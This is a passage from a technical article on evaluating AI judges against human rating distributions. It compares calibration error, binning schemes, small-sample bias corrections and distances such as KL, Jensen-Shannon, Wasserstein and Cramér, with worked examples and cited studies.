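- The distribution error is the total variation distance, ½ Σₖ |pₖ − πₖ|, where πₖ is the human share of label k. It equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

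Temperature scaling removed about four fifths of the ECE but only about a sixth of the distance to the human distributions. Baan and colleagues found that after scaling, the model made fewer severe errors on individual items but also got fewer items almost exactly right. The average signed entropy error went from −0.26 to 0.12, which means the model went from being more certain than people to being less certain.

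Two imitation classifiers, each built from a random sample of 20 of the 100 votes on each item, showed what a good result would look like. Their distribution errors had nearly identical spreads. RoBERTa's errors extended to much higher values, with or without scaling.

The RoBERTa figures are dated, since that model is far weaker than the language models used as judges in 2026. The 0.03 is also a best case, because the researchers chose the temperature of 2.0 for having the lowest ECE on the test items themselves. Another temperature might have reduced the distance further. Neither limitation affects the oracle's 0.25, which follows from the definition and how much the raters disagreed.

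A proper scoring rule is best on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Baan and colleagues' distribution error, which they call proper, lacks this property when the human shares come from a small panel. Suppose 60% of people would say yes to an item, and one rater labels it. A judge that states 0.6 has an expected distance of 0.48 from that rater's answer, while a judge that states 1 has an expected distance of 0.40. Even with five raters, the statement with the lowest expected distance on an item with 90% yes is 1, not 0.9. With 100 labels per item the problem is small, but few datasets have that many.

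### Individual labels meet the requirement

The oracle argument rules out measuring calibration against the majority label, but not against individual raters' labels. If a judge's probability for every item equals the share of humans who say yes, then a randomly drawn rater has a 70% chance of saying yes to each item the judge gives 0.7, and the same rate holds across all such items together. Li and colleagues state this as a general result, and it is why the matching judge scores 0 in the right-hand column. The requirement that Baan and colleagues set is therefore a reason to change the reference label, but not to stop measuring calibration, as their title asks.

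Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) take this route in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They keep ECE but draw each item's label at random from its raters' answers, repeat the draw 100 times and average the results. They first compared the two kinds of label on artificial data with three clusters of points. The label was certain in two clusters, but in the middle one 70% of labels were of one class and 30% of another, so the majority label there was always the first class. They trained a small neural network and fitted temperature scaling, both on majority labels. Temperature scaling lowered the network's calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which sharpens the probabilities, so the correction made the model more certain on the points where the labels were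 split. Two other standard corrections also ended near 9.7% against individual labels.

They found the same problem with real raters. On ChaosNLI, a large version of RoBERTa had a calibration error of 27.8% against individual labels before any correction. Fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced the error to 10.6%, and fitting it to the observed share of raters choosing each label reduced it to 3.2%. Both corrections adjust only the temperature, so the difference comes from the labels used to fit it.

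Majority labels do have a legitimate use, because a judge's confidence in its own verdict differs from its forecast of how people will split. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) draws this distinction for a system that answers questions. Confidence helps decide when the system should decline to answer, but an evenly spread distribution could mean either that every answer is plausible or that the system doesn't know the answer.

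The right answer from an AI judge depends on which question it is asked about a reply. For item C in the running example, the right answer is 0.6 if the question is what share of people say yes, 0.68 if it is how likely a panel of five is to have a yes majority, and 1 if it is whether most of the population says yes. An evaluator who asks the judge how likely its verdict is to match the panel's should score the answer against the panel's majority, while one who wants the share of people who say yes needs individual labels.

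### Perfectly calibrated and unable to tell items apart

The constant judge also has a calibration error of 0 against individual labels, because its fixed prediction of 0.6 matches the overall share of yes. But it can't distinguish item A, which 90% of people accept, from item D, which 20% accept. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts 0.5 for every picture in a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, point out more generally that always predicting the overall frequency of each class gives perfect calibration.

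This makes calibration error a poor way to choose between judges. The constant judge has a calibration error of 0, although it differs from the human share by 0.20 on average and by 0.40 on item D. The near judge has a worse calibration error, 0.0675, although it is never more than 0.12 from the human share. Anyone who knows the overall share of yes can get a perfect score by having a judge repeat it for every item.

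The same cancellation also lowers the binned error of less extreme judges. Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to majority labels, then measured the gap on each ChaosNLI item between a model's confidence and the share of people who chose its top label. The average gap was between 19% and 25%, depending on how much people disagreed. Two models corrected this way had binned errors of only 10.6% and 11.6%, because overestimates on some items offset underestimates on others with similar confidence.

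Calibration to individual labels also combines human disagreement with uncertainty in the judge's predictions. A judge that often can't predict which replies people will like must give moderate probabilities to be calibrated, even for replies on which nearly everyone agrees. The constant judge's 0.6 on item A correctly reflects its limited information, but it is not an estimate of how people split on that item.

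### How many bins, and where to put them

Equal-width bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, are the most common choice, but they work badly if most confidences are close together. The overconfident judge's replies would all fall in the top bin. Equal-count bins, made by sorting the items by probability and cutting the list into groups of the same size, avoid this problem. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two in simulations modelled on image classifiers. Equal-count bins gave the less biased result for each of the three binned estimators they tested, most clearly where the confidences were heavily skewed.

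The number of bins involves a trade-off. Wide bins hide errors because a judge's overestimates and underestimates can cancel within a bin. If the near judge's probabilities of yes go into two bins split at 0.5, items C and D share a bin. Its underestimate of 0.12 on C and its overestimate of 0.05 on D partly cancel, and the calibration error drops from 0.0675 to 0.0425.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error. For any set of bins, they can construct a case where the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures. With 15 bins, its measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

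Narrow bins contain few labels, so their observed frequencies are noisy. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. They propose starting with two equal-count bins and adding more as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. A drop suggests that the bins have become too noisy, since people should say yes more often to items the judge gives a higher probability. This assumption is reasonable for most judges but could fail for a very poor one.

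### Why small samples make a judge look miscalibrated

Chance moves the observed frequency away from the true one, and ECE counts every such difference as error, whether it is up or down. The estimate therefore tends to be too high when the judge is well calibrated. In a bin with n_b independent labels and a true frequency p, a perfectly calibrated judge will show an average gap of about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n_b)

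With 20 labels per bin and probabilities near 0.5, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated judge an estimated calibration error of about 0.09 on average. This falls to 0.03 with 200 labels per bin and to 0.009 with 2,000. A perfectly calibrated judge could therefore score worse on a small test set than a miscalibrated judge does on a large one.

Roelofs and colleagues measured how this bias affects practical decisions. In one simulation, an evaluator with fewer than 500 labels could reliably detect miscalibration only if it was above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 labels. The bias can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong recalibration method. For each of ten image classifiers, they used a careful estimate of the true error to find the best of three methods. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same method for three of the ten classifiers, and choosing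 by their adaptive-bin estimator did so for seven.

Another remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Meteorologists developed an estimator of this kind, which Kumar and colleagues apply to the squared error. In a bin where the judge's probability is s and the observed frequency among n_b labels is f, it replaces the squared gap with

(s − f)² − f(1 − f) / (n_b − 1)

The subtracted term estimates how large the squared gap would be from chance alone. Suppose the judge says 0.5 and 12 of 20 labels are yes. The squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.24 / 19 = 0.0126, so the result is −0.0026, and the gap is no larger than chance would produce. If 120 of 200 labels are yes, the correction is only 0.0012 and most of the squared gap remains. Negative values should stay in the average over bins, because setting them to zero would bring back the upward bias.

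Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to the number of bins with the ordinary estimator, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins with the corrected estimator. Roelofs and colleagues found that the corrected estimator did better than their adaptive-bin method when a model was perfectly calibrated, and slightly worse in their realistic cases. Both methods did better than ordinary ECE with equal-width bins.

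The same upward bias affects the result from Tao and colleagues. They computed ECE separately for each of 100 draws of one label per item, so averaging the results did not remove the bias. Their ChaosNLI test set had about 1,550 items. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE between 2% and 3% on it, so the 3.2% that remained after fitting to the observed shares may be mostly noise. Computing ECE once, using each item's observed share, would have reduced that noise.

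### Five ratings of one reply are not five independent ratings

The formulas for chance so far assume that the labels in a bin are independent. Several ratings of one item aren't, because they all depend on that item's human share. Suppose a bin contains 20 replies with five ratings each, and the judge gives 0.5 to all of them. People say yes 90% of the time to half of the population of such replies and 10% of the time to the other half, so the judge is calibrated. If the 100 ratings were independent, the observed frequency would have a standard deviation of 0.05. The actual figure is 0.094, because a sample of 20 replies can easily contain more of one kind than of the other. Even unlimited raters for those 20 replies would only reduce it to 0.089, so adding replies would help much more than adding raters.

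Mimori and colleagues account for this in their version of the corrected estimator. They compute the observed share for each item, then the variance of those shares within the bin. The correction is that variance divided by one less than the number of items, so the number of ratings affects it only through the shares. In their simulations of a perfect predictor with two or five ratings per item, the corrected estimates were much closer to the true error of zero than the uncorrected ones. When each item has one label, the formula reduces to the meteorologists' estimator.

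A confidence interval for the calibration error should come from resampling whole items, because resampling individual ratings would make the interval too narrow. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeps all the ratings of each drawn item, and recomputes the calibration error. Repeating this 1,000 times, the number Kumar and colleagues used for their intervals, shows how much the estimate varies. To compare two judges, the evaluator should score both on the same resampled items and take the difference between their calibration errors.

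Resampling does not remove the upward bias. The evaluator can estimate its size by repeatedly simulating ratings from the judge's own probabilities, with the real number of raters per item, and computing the calibration error each time. The average of these errors is the noise floor, the score expected of a judge that matches the human distribution exactly. A real score above the usual range of simulated scores is evidence that the judge does not match the human distribution, but it doesn't prove miscalibration, because a calibrated judge that can't tell items apart also produces more variation than the simulation allows for.

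### A class-wise calculation with ten bins

The procedure that Maia Polo and colleagues use brings several of these choices together, and it is simple enough to copy. Take 1,000 pairs of responses, each with one human label: A wins, tie or B wins. For ties, sort the pairs by the judge's probability of a tie and cut the list into ten groups of 100. In each group, compute the judge's average probability of a tie and the share of pairs that people labelled a tie. With invented numbers, the result might be:

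| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Labelled a tie | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Gap | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The ten gaps average 0.062, which is the error for ties. The evaluator then sorts the pairs again by the probability that A wins, and once more by the probability that B wins. If those errors are 0.048 and 0.055, the judge's class-wise calibration error is the average of the three, 0.055. The rows also show that the judge's low tie probabilities are too low and its high ones too high, even though its overall prediction of 19% ties is close to the 18% that people report.

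Estimating the judge's distribution from repeated runs can complicate the sorting. With ten runs, every probability is a multiple of 0.1, so hundreds of pairs may have the same value and the list can't be cut into ten distinct groups. Pairs with equal probabilities should stay together, and the gaps then need weights because the groups differ in size.

Class-wise errors are comparable only between tests with the same number of possible ratings. On a long scale, most of the possible ratings for most items have a probability near zero, and people and the judge rarely choose them, so many of the gaps are tiny. Tao and colleagues report confidence and class-wise calibration errors for uncorrected models, measured against individual labels. On ChaosNLI, which has three labels, the large RoBERTa model had a confidence calibration error of 27.8% and a class-wise error of 18.6%. On a set of images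 with ten categories, another model's errors were 5.0% and 1.1%.

The groups of 100 are also small enough for chance to affect the measured error noticeably. Maia Polo and colleagues tested on at most 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, with one label per pair. In a group where a third of users choose a given outcome, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.04, so a judge with a class-wise error of that size on such a test set is hard to distinguish from a perfectly calibrated one.

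## KL divergence and other distances between rating distributions

The constant judge has no calibration error because its mistakes on different items cancel. They can't cancel if the evaluator compares the judge with people on each item before averaging. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure for that comparison.

### Cross-entropy minus entropy

Write πₖ for the share of people who give an item rating k, and qₖ for the judge's probability of that rating. The entropy of the human distribution is

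H(π) = −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ

It is highest when every rating is equally common. Cross-entropy keeps the human shares as weights but takes the logarithm of the judge's probabilities:

H(π, q) = −Σₖ πₖ ln qₖ

This is the judge's average log loss. Each rating that a person gives costs the judge −ln of the probability it assigned to that rating, so the cost is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. KL divergence is the difference between the two quantities:

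KL(π ‖ q) = H(π, q) − H(π) = Σₖ πₖ ln(πₖ / qₖ)

Cross-entropy equals human entropy plus KL divergence. The entropy is the log loss a judge would have if it predicted the human distribution exactly, and the KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting a different distribution. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Natural logarithms give these quantities in nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

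On item C, 60% of people say yes and the overconfident judge gives yes a probability of 0.99:

- Human entropy: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673
- Cross-entropy: −0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 = 0.006 + 1.842 = 1.848
- KL divergence: 1.848 − 0.673 = 1.175, or about 1.18 nats

Nearly all of the cross-entropy comes from the 40% of raters who say no. Raising the judge's probability of yes by less than 0.01, from 0.99 to 0.999, would add 0.92 nats to its KL divergence.

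| Nats | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human entropy | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.673 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| KL, matching judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL, overconfident judge | 0.144 | 0.778 | 1.175 | 0.429 | 0.631 |
| KL, constant judge | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.335 | 0.146 |
| KL, near judge | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

An average KL divergence in nats is easier to read as a ratio of probabilities. The overconfident judge's average is 0.631 nats, and e to the power −0.631 is 0.53, so on a geometric average it gives people's ratings about half the probability that the human distribution gives them. For the near judge, the ratio is 0.99. The constant judge ignores the replies, so its average of 0.146 nats is a useful baseline. The overconfident judge does much worse than this baseline, even though it picks the majority's answer every time.

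The same gap in probability produces a higher KL divergence when people nearly agree. The near judge is 0.05 too low on both A and B, but its KL divergence is about twice as high on A, where 90% of people say yes.

Human entropy is the same for every judge on a given set of items, so cross-entropy and KL divergence always rank judges the same way. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports both for image classifiers and notes that they differ only by the entropy of the human labels. The choice between them matters when comparing scores across datasets. A cross-entropy of 0.7 would be excellent on replies like item C, where human entropy alone is 0.673, but poor on replies that everyone rates alike. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they cover the same cases,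 since some cases are harder to predict. Subtracting human entropy removes part of that problem, but the way people split can still be harder to predict in one dataset than in another.

### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric. For the overconfident judge on item C, swapping π and q gives 0.46 instead of 1.18. The two directions can also rank judges differently. Suppose people rate how offensive a joke is, and 48% give it a 1, 1% a 2, 2% a 3, 1% a 4 and 48% a 5.

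| Judge's distribution | Human-to-judge KL | Judge-to-human KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every rating | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 0.96 for a 1 and 0.01 for each other rating | 1.54 | 0.62 |

Human-to-judge KL weights each rating by how many raters chose it. The second judge does badly because it gives almost no probability to a rating of 5, which nearly half the raters chose. Judge-to-human KL weights each rating by the judge's own probability, so the second judge's low probability for 5 hardly counts. The first judge does badly on this measure because it puts a probability of 0.6 on ratings from 2 to 4, which almost nobody gave.

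The human-to-judge direction is the natural choice for validating a judge against people. It measures the extra log loss on the ratings people give, and it is infinite only if the judge assigns zero probability to a rating that somebody chose. The reverse direction is infinite whenever the judge assigns any probability to a rating that nobody chose. This happens on most items when there are five raters and a five-point scale.

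The order of the arguments in published KL divergence formulas needs checking. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, print KL divergence with the forecast first and the observations second. But the property they prove for it comes from the log score, whose divergence puts the observations first, so anyone who copied the printed formula would compute the wrong direction.

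### Item by item or pooled

An evaluator could also total the human ratings and the judge's probabilities across a dataset and compare the two totals. This pooled comparison measures agreement over the whole dataset, not on each item. Suppose a judge produces exactly the four human distributions but assigns them to the wrong items, giving a probability of yes of 0.2 to item A, 0.6 to B, 0.7 to C and 0.9 to D.

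| KL divergence | Averaged over items | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Matching judge | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident judge | 0.631 | 0.050 |
| Constant judge | 0.146 | 0 |
| Near judge | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Shuffled judge | 0.638 | 0 |

The shuffled judge predicts 60% yes overall, which matches the human ratings, so its pooled divergence is zero. But it is the worst of the five judges when scored item by item, because it recommends the replies people dislike and rejects the ones they like best. The near judge is close on every item, yet it has a higher pooled divergence than the shuffled judge.

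Pooling can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so a high pooled value always indicates a poor match between the judge and the raters. The match may still be poor when the pooled value is low. A pooled comparison does suit a survey-like question, such as what share of a chatbot's replies people would call helpful, but it can't show whether the judge correctly identifies those replies.

### Distances with an upper limit

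KL divergence has no maximum, so a single item can dominate the average if the judge is nearly certain about it and human raters disagree. Several other measures avoid this problem.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (π + q)/2:

JS(π, q) = ½ KL(π ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first. It is always finite, because the average of the two distributions has some probability wherever either one does. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for two distributions that share no rating. For the overconfident judge on item C, it is 0.143 nats.

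Papers report Jensen-Shannon divergence on different scales and may label any of them "JSD". Lyu and colleagues use its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, with natural logarithms, which gives 0.378 for the same case. Elangovan and colleagues use base-2 logarithms and no square root, which gives 0.206.

**Manhattan distance**, Σₖ |πₖ − qₖ|, is exactly twice the **total variation distance** that Baan and colleagues use, and it runs from 0 to 2. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses it alongside **squared error**,

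SE(π, q) = Σₖ (πₖ − qₖ)²

which that paper calls the soft Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It also runs from 0 to 2. On item C the overconfident judge is off by 0.39 on yes and by 0.39 on no, so its total variation distance is 0.39, its Manhattan distance 0.78 and its squared error 0.304.

| Average over items A to D | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
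| Matching judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident judge | 0.631 | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.140 |
| Constant judge | 0.146 | 0.039 | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| Near judge | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.0675 | 0.011 |

All four measures rank the judges in the same order, but they differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. The overconfident judge is more than four times as far from the human ratings as the constant judge by KL divergence, but only 8% further by squared error. The better measure depends on how the probabilities will be used. If a filter relies on a judge's estimate of a 1% chance that readers will object, and 40% object, the judge has failed badly. If someone only wants to plot how people will split, an error of 0.39 matters equally whether the judge gave 0.99 or 0.21.

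A looser check measures only whether the judge is uncertain about the items that divide people. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) computes the correlation between the entropy of a model's distribution and the entropy of the human one. This correlation isn't enough on its own, because swapping yes and no leaves entropy unchanged. A judge that gave the human distributions with yes and no swapped on every item would still score a correlation of 1.

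### Elangovan's binned distance

Three human ratings per item give only a crude distribution, and even three can be expensive to collect. Elangovan and colleagues therefore propose a compromise between comparing distributions item by item and pooling all the items. They put items into bins by their median human rating, or by their most frequent label if the ratings have no order. In each bin they pool all the human ratings and all the judge's ratings and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two pools. They then average over bins, weighting each by its number of items. If seven of ten summaries have a median of 4 and each has three raters, the 21 human ratings in the bin for 4 are compared with all the judge's ratings of those seven summaries.

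On SummEval's coherence ratings, the binned divergence, which can't exceed 1 in base 2, was 0.36 for Mistral Large, 0.39 for G-Eval (a judge built on GPT-4) and 0.51 for Claude 3 Sonnet. On the 12% of summaries where all three experts gave the same rating, it was about 0.70 for all three judges. A chart of the same bins showed that Mistral diverged partly because it gave hardly any summaries a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of them.

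Binned divergence and agreement scores can also rank judges differently. On 38 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses, GPT-4 as a judge matched the human majority 61% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 50%, but Sonnet had the better (lower) binned divergence, 0.13 against 0.18. These results are weak evidence about which judge is better, because there were so few comparisons and GPT-4 gave one verdict per item while Sonnet gave 20.

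Binning has the same weakness as pooling, but on a smaller scale. In the running example, a judge that swapped its probabilities for items A and C would still score a perfect 0, because most people say yes to both items, which puts them in the same bin. Its item-level KL divergence would be 0.134, almost as bad as the constant judge's. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that if every rater gives an item a 1 and the judge gives it a 4, pooling can hide the mismatch unless it happens often.

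A second difficulty, which they don't discuss, is that sorting items into bins by their human ratings makes the ratings within each bin look more unanimous than people are. Suppose 60% of people would say yes to every item and each item gets three raters. In the bin with a yes majority, 78% of the ratings are yes, and in the other bin 27% are. A judge that correctly predicts 60% for every item gets a binned divergence of about 0.05, however many items there are.

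### Ratings that have an order

None of the distances so far takes the order of the ratings into account. That suits labels with no order, such as "A wins" and "B wins", but on a rating scale a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) say the main limitation of KL divergence is that it ignores this closeness, so a model gets no credit for an answer that is almost right.

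Two measures for ordered scales use cumulative probabilities. Write F_π(k) for the share of people who give a rating of k or lower, and F_q(k) for the judge's probability of a rating of k or lower. On a scale from 1 to K, the **Wasserstein distance** is

W(π, q) = Σₖ |F_π(k) − F_q(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

It equals the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting probability times the number of points it moves. The **ranked probability score**, or RPS, squares the differences and scores the judge against one person's rating y:

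RPS(q, y) = Σₖ (F_q(k) − 1[y ≤ k])², for k from 1 to K − 1

Averaged over raters, the RPS splits into two terms, as cross-entropy does. The first, Σₖ F_π(k)(1 − F_π(k)), depends only on how much the raters disagree. The second, Σₖ (F_π(k) − F_q(k))², is the distance between the judge's distribution and the raters', called the Cramér distance.

Suppose every rater gives a reply a 5. Two judges each give a probability of 0.2 to a 5. One puts the remaining 0.8 on a 4, which is one point off, and the other puts it on a 1, which is four points off.

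| | Miss by one point | Miss by four points | Maximum on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.61 | 1.61 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Total variation distance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Manhattan distance | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Squared error | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Cramér distance | 0.64 | 2.56 | 4 |

The order of the ratings also matters when a distribution serves as a training target. Lyu and colleagues trained a correction for AI judges on individual human ratings, once with the RPS and once with cross-entropy. On ordered scales, the version trained with the RPS had a smaller Jensen-Shannon distance to the human distributions in 39 of 42 comparisons. For the judge Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.370 with the RPS and 0.389 with cross-entropy. Measured by the RPS itself, the gain was only 0.002, so the benefit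 of this choice is likely to be small.

Ordered distances have a drawback on items whose ratings have two peaks. For the joke that 45% of people rate 1, 10% rate 3 and 45% rate 5, a judge that puts 0.96 on 3 and 0.01 on each other rating has a Wasserstein distance of 1.74, while a judge that puts 0.96 on 1 has a distance of 1.90. The first judge scores better even though only 10% of people gave the rating it favours. KL divergence favours the second judge, with 1.60 against 3.20 for the first. Ordered distances also treat the steps of the scale as equal, and Elangovan and colleagues note that the step from "neutral" to "agree" may differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

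### Why LeWiDi-2025 dropped cross-entropy

In the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared task, teams predict how people will split over a text. The first two editions scored predicted distributions by cross-entropy. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) explain that the third edition dropped it because Rizzi and colleagues (2024) had found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively in several ways, and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit yes/no labels better. Rizzi and colleagues also cautioned that none of the measures they examined compared systems fairly on tasks with more than two classes.

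Cross-entropy has two oddities that are easy to reproduce with the running example. The first is that a perfect prediction doesn't score zero. The matching judge scores 0.673 on item C, which is worse than the 0.654 of a judge that gives yes a probability of 0.52 when everybody says yes. KL divergence removes this problem but shares the second one, which is that errors of the same size can get different scores. On item B, where 70% of people say yes, judges that give yes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.41 are both off by 0.29, but their KL divergences are 0.78 and 0.17. Manhattan distance is 0.58 for both.

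The organisers used Manhattan distance for irony detection and, in an adapted form, for a task like those in ChaosNLI where raters could pick several labels. They used Wasserstein distance for two tasks with ordered ratings, sarcasm from 1 to 6 and paraphrase from −5 to 5. Afterwards they judged both measures intuitive and robust, but noted that the maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the rating scale. It is 5 for sarcasm and 10 for paraphrase, so the overall winner's scores of 0.746 on sarcasm and 1.200 on paraphrase can't be compared directly.

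Competitors adapt to the measure the organisers choose. One team trained its irony model to minimise the absolute differences that make up Manhattan distance, and it tied for first place on that task. Each irony item had about five raters. Under Manhattan distance, the best prediction for a yes/no item is the median of the shares that panels of that size would produce. If 30% of the population finds a reply ironic, that median is 20%. A model that learns this objective well will therefore understate minority views on some items.

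### Scoring against a single rating

The best argument for log loss is that it still works when each item has only one rater. A single rating y gives the judge a loss of −ln q_y. Over many raters this loss averages −Σₖ πₖ ln qₖ, which is the cross-entropy with the full human distribution. So the average log loss over thousands of items with one label each is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average cross-entropy. Single labels aren't enough to estimate the human entropy, and KL divergence computed directly from small panels is biased, but neither is needed to compare two judges, because the human entropy is the same for both and cancels. The overconfident judge's cross-entropy is 1.159 and the near judge's is 0.540. The gap of 0.618 is also the gap between their KL divergences.

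Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a judge gets its best expected score by reporting the human distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the wider use of such rules to the 1970s, when they became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues extended the idea from single observations to distances between a forecast and a small sample. They proved that if a distance is derived from a proper scoring rule, the true distribution gets the best expected score at any sample size. KL divergence from observations to forecast, squared error and the Cramér distance all have this property, but Wasserstein distance does not. In one of their simulations, it favoured a forecast that was too narrow even with 25 observations.

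The table shows the measures for the running example, with one randomly chosen rater per reply. On a yes/no question, Wasserstein distance equals total variation, and the RPS is half the squared error.

| Score against one rater per reply | Best probability to state if 90% say yes | Matching judge | Overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.9 | 0.527 | 1.159 |
| Squared error | 0.9 | 0.350 | 0.490 |
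| RPS | 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.245 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.998 | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 | 0.365 | 0.248 |
| Total variation, Wasserstein | 1 | 0.350 | 0.255 |

The overconfident judge scores better on total variation, Wasserstein distance and Jensen-Shannon distance than the judge that matches the human distribution exactly. Adding a few raters corrects this error. With five raters per reply, the matching judge has the lower total variation, at 0.147 compared with 0.246. Subtler distortions take more raters to correct. If 90% of people say yes and three raters label each item, as in SummEval, a judge still gets the lowest expected Jensen-Shannon distance by predicting yes with certainty.

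On an ordered scale, the flaw in Wasserstein distance is that the best strategy against a single rating is to put all the probability on the median rating. Bellemare and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a neural network to predict the year a song was written, with one correct year per song. Training on the Cramér distance gave the best predictions, even when they measured the results by Wasserstein distance, while training on Wasserstein distance gave clearly worse ones.

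No measure can have every attractive property. Gneiting and Raftery cite Leonard Savage's 1971 result that, on a yes/no question, a symmetric distance that comes from a proper scoring rule must be proportional to the squared difference between the two probabilities. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are symmetric but not proportional to the squared difference, so neither comes from a proper scoring rule. Log loss depends only on the probability of the rating that the person gave, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof that every proper score with this property is equivalent to log loss. This property also means that log loss doesn't account for whether a judge missed by one point or four.

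Some proper scores therefore avoid the objections raised to cross-entropy at LeWiDi. Squared error, which is bounded, symmetric and zero for a perfect match, could have replaced Manhattan distance on the irony task, and the Cramér distance could have replaced Wasserstein distance on the two rating scales. An evaluator who wants to penalize near-zero probabilities for views that people hold still has reason to prefer KL divergence, because squared error gives the overconfident judge and the constant one nearly the same score.

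## Estimating KL divergence from a few ratings per item

KL divergence compares a judge with the human distribution, but an evaluator knows only the share of a few raters who chose each label. On average, putting those shares into the formula overestimates the divergence for every judge, including one that matches the human distribution exactly.

### How much a small panel adds

Suppose 80% of people would rate a reply 4, 15% would rate it 3 and 5% would rate it 5, and a judge assigns exactly those probabilities. Its true KL divergence is zero. Five raters can't reproduce these shares, because each rater counts for 20%. If all five choose 4, which happens 33% of the time, the formula gives ln(1 / 0.8) = 0.22 nats. Even the closest possible result, four 4s and one 3, gives 0.06 nats. The average over all 21 possible sets of counts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.198 nats.

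The algebra shows where this comes from. Write π̂ for the observed shares from m raters. The computed KL divergence is the cross-entropy with those shares minus their entropy. The cross-entropy is right on average, because the observed shares are. The entropy is too low on average, because small panels tend to look more unanimous than the population. So the expected result is

E[KL(π̂ ‖ q)] = KL(π ‖ q) + H(π) − E[H(π̂)]

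In the example, the human entropy is 0.613 and the expected entropy of five ratings is 0.415, which leaves the 0.198. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive a simple approximation for this bias:

H(π) − E[H(π̂)] ≈ (K − 1) / (2m)

K is the number of different ratings people use for the item. With three different ratings and five raters, the approximation gives 0.2 nats. It is less accurate when a rating is rare. If 98% of people say yes, using five raters adds 0.049 nats, about half of the 0.1 that the approximation gives.

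The table gives the expected average KL divergence of the four judges in the running example, by the number of people who rate each reply.

| Raters per reply | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching judge | 0.527 | 0.193 | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Near judge | 0.540 | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.069 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Constant judge | 0.673 | 0.339 | 0.261 | 0.202 | 0.151 | 0.146 |
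| Overconfident judge | 1.159 | 0.825 | 0.747 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 0.631 |

The bias doesn't depend on q, so it adds the same amount to the score of every judge in a column. The differences between judges, and therefore their order, remain correct on average. A particular sample can still put two close judges in the wrong order by chance.

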